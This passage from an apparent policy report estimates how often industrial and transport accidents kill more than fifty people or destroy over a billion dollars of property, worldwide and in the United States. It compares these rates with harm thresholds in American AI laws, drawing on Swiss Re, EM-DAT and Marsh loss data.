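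About 20 such disasters a year means one every 18 days on average, and about a 19% chance that a given month has none. Airliner disasters, at 1.7 a year, make up less than a tenth of the total.

More disasters must cross the casualty threshold, but neither list can show how many. Swiss Re includes accidents with at least fifty injuries, serious or not. But it would leave out an accident with 19 deaths and 49 serious injuries, which crosses the threshold with 68 casualties, unless the accident was also expensive.

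### Missing disasters and the trend

In early September 2025, a boat sank in Niger State, Nigeria. Officials gave death tolls ranging from about 30 to about 60, so the table for 2025 leaves it out. River boats in Nigeria and Congo are often overloaded, and nobody has a full list of their passengers, so accidents like these are the most likely to be missing or undercounted.

Splitting disasters by country can also hide some of them. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* explains that the database reports a disaster's effects country by country, so a search for entries with more than fifty deaths would miss a border accident that killed 30 people on each side.

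Published lists of famous accidents are even less complete. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation* analyses 105 major industrial incidents from 1971 to 2010. Five of those between December 2003 and December 2006 killed more than fifty people: two pipeline explosions in Lagos (466 and 260 deaths), a gas well blowout in Chongqing (243), and coal mine explosions at Fuxin in China (210) and in northern Mexico (65). The list leaves out at least three Chinese coal mine explosions from the same three years, which killed 148, 166 and 171 people. It suits a study of causes, but a rate calculated from it would be much too low.

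Swiss Re's count of man-made disasters of all sizes fell from about 250 in 2005 to 155 in 2015, 109 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The fall is probably real, because Swiss Re has not raised the number of deaths that qualifies an event for the count, although world population has grown. Reporting has also improved since 2005, which would make the true fall steeper.

It is less clear that disasters killing more than fifty people have become rarer overall, although large airliner crashes and large Chinese mine explosions plainly have. The estimate for 2009 to 2018 is about 20 disasters a year, and the count for 2025 is at least 16. A count of that size has a margin of error of about four, so the two figures are consistent with no change.

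### Property losses in the oil, gas and chemical industries

The best record of physical damage is the latest edition of insurance broker Marsh's list, *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025*. It counts property damage, debris removal and clean-up, but not lost production, injuries or liability claims. This measure is close to the AI laws' "damage to, or loss of, property". Seven losses exceed a billion dollars in December 2025 prices.

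| Loss | At the time | At end-2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha platform, North Sea, 1988 | $850 million | $2,530 million |
| Chemical plant, Pasadena, Texas, 1989 | $675 million | $1,956 million |
| Refinery, Abu Dhabi, 2017 | $1,000 million | $1,249 million |
| Baker platform, Gulf of Mexico, 1989 | $400 million | $1,159 million |
| Ekofisk platform, North Sea, 2009 | $750 million | $1,137 million |
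| Roncador platform, Brazil, 2001 | $500 million | $1,097 million |
| Gas plant, Longford, Australia, 1998 | $443 million | $1,048 million |

Seven losses in 52 years is a rate of 0.13 a year, or a 13% chance of at least one in a given year. None exceeded a billion dollars at the time it happened. Marsh's rounded figure for Abu Dhabi is exactly $1 billion, and the laws require more than that. A refinery fire at Martinez, California, in February 2025 came close, at $950 million.

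The choice of price index matters for losses near a billion dollars. Marsh uses cost indices for the industry, which have mostly risen faster than consumer prices. Insurance Journal (2010) gave Marsh's figures as $1.6 billion for Piper Alpha and $1.3 billion for Pasadena, and both have since risen by about half or more. With consumer prices, Roncador and Longford would drop to about $0.9 billion, and the 2019 chemical explosion at Xiangshui in China would rise from $969 million to just over a billion. The Xiangshui figure is doubtful under either index, because Marsh's original estimate of $800 million is almost three times the official Chinese one.

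Marsh's figures exclude liability claims, and so leave out damage to neighbours' property. Marsh puts the Toulouse explosion of 2001 at $943 million in today's dollars, but French insurers' estimates, which include damaged homes, were well over a billion dollars at the time. For Deepwater Horizon, Marsh lists $830 million for the rig, and adding the lost oil and the well brings the total above a billion dollars. With these two disasters included, the count is nine in 52 years, or 0.17 a year.

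Marsh reports that claims for interrupted business have historically averaged three times the property damage. At that ratio, $250 million of property damage means a total cost of a billion dollars. Nearly all of the hundred losses on the list involved at least $250 million of property damage, but only seven reached a billion dollars in property damage alone.

### How quickly large losses become rare

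The same calculation works for the dollar losses on Marsh's list. The smallest is $227 million, and 7 of the 100 exceed a billion, which implies a slope of about 1.8. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found a much lower slope of about 0.7 for the cost of nuclear incidents above $30 million. If losses in the oil, gas and chemical industries had followed the nuclear slope, Marsh's list would contain about 35 losses above a billion dollars:

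100 × (227/1,000)^0.7 ≈ 35

One likely reason for the difference is that damage from a fire is mostly limited to the value of the site and its surroundings, while a release of radioactive material can make a whole region unusable. The nuclear study also found no upper limit on damage in the record of actual accidents, though safety analyses assumed one. The rate for one technology is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, especially where the damage can spread.

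Other industries add a few more billion-dollar losses. According to Swiss Re (2026), man-made disasters worldwide cost $15 billion in 2025 and an average of $13 billion a year over the previous decade, at 2025 prices. Even if each disaster cost just over a billion dollars, there could be only about a dozen a year. The actual number must be far lower, because the total covers roughly a hundred disasters and includes business interruption as well as property damage. These figures exclude wildfires, even those started by power lines, because Swiss Re counts them as natural disasters.

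Since 2000, at least eight accidents without a natural trigger have destroyed more than a billion dollars of property at today's prices: Toulouse, Roncador, Ekofisk, Deepwater Horizon, Tianjin, Abu Dhabi, Beirut and Baltimore's Key Bridge. At least eight more disasters combined a natural hazard with a technological failure: the New Orleans levee failures in Hurricane Katrina, Fukushima, the Texas blackout, and five fires started by power lines (Thomas in 2017, Camp and Woolsey in 2018, Lahaina and Eaton). The total is at least 16 in 26 years, or about 0.6 a year.

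### The American rate

The AI laws are American, so the US rate may be more relevant than the global one. Between 2000 and 2025, six US accidents not involving a natural disaster or an attack each killed more than fifty people.

| Accident | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Alaska Airlines 261, off California, 2000 | 88 |
| American Airlines 587, New York, 2001 | 265 |
| Station nightclub fire, Rhode Island, 2003 | 100 |
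| Contaminated steroid injections, several states, 2012 | 64 |
| Champlain Towers South, Florida, 2021 | 98 |
| PSA 5342, Washington, 2025 | 67 |

Six disasters in 26 years is a rate of 0.23 a year. Five more disasters combined a natural hazard with a failure of technology: the New Orleans levees in 2005, the collapse of Puerto Rico's power grid after Hurricane Maria in 2017, the Camp fire, the Texas blackout and Lahaina. In New Orleans, some floodwalls gave way before the water reached the level they were supposed to withstand. The 2003 blackout and the contaminated heparin of 2007 to 2008 probably belong on the list too, but their tolls are less certain.

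The table leaves out the September 11 attacks. It also leaves out vehicle defects such as GM's ignition switch, because the deaths they caused came from many separate crashes.

| Measure, 2000–2025 | World, per year | United States, per year | Chance of at least one in a year, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths, no natural hazard | About 20 | 0.23 | 21% |
| More than 50 deaths, natural hazards included | More than 20 | 0.42 | 34% |
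| Same, with the two uncertain cases | More than 20 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Over $1 billion of property, no natural hazard | At least 0.31 | At least 0.08 | 7% |
| Over $1 billion of property, natural hazards included | At least 0.62 | At least 0.35 | 29% |

The American figures have wide margins of error. Six events give a rate between roughly 0.14 and 0.33 a year, and the rate of 0.08 a year is based on only two accidents (Deepwater Horizon and the Key Bridge), which are too few for a reliable estimate.

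The United States has about 4% of the world's people but about 1% of its accidents with more than fifty deaths. Most of the sixteen disasters of 2025 happened in countries where boats are more often overloaded and fire and building rules are weaker or less well enforced. The American share of billion-dollar property losses is far larger, at 9 of 16, partly because American houses and bridges cost more to replace. That share is also somewhat exaggerated, because American power-line fires and their insured losses are unusually well documented.

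Counting serious injuries along with deaths would raise the American rate, because Asiana 214 would then count. A head-on train collision at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, killed 25 people in 2008 and sent about a hundred to hospital, so it would also count if at least 26 of them were seriously injured.
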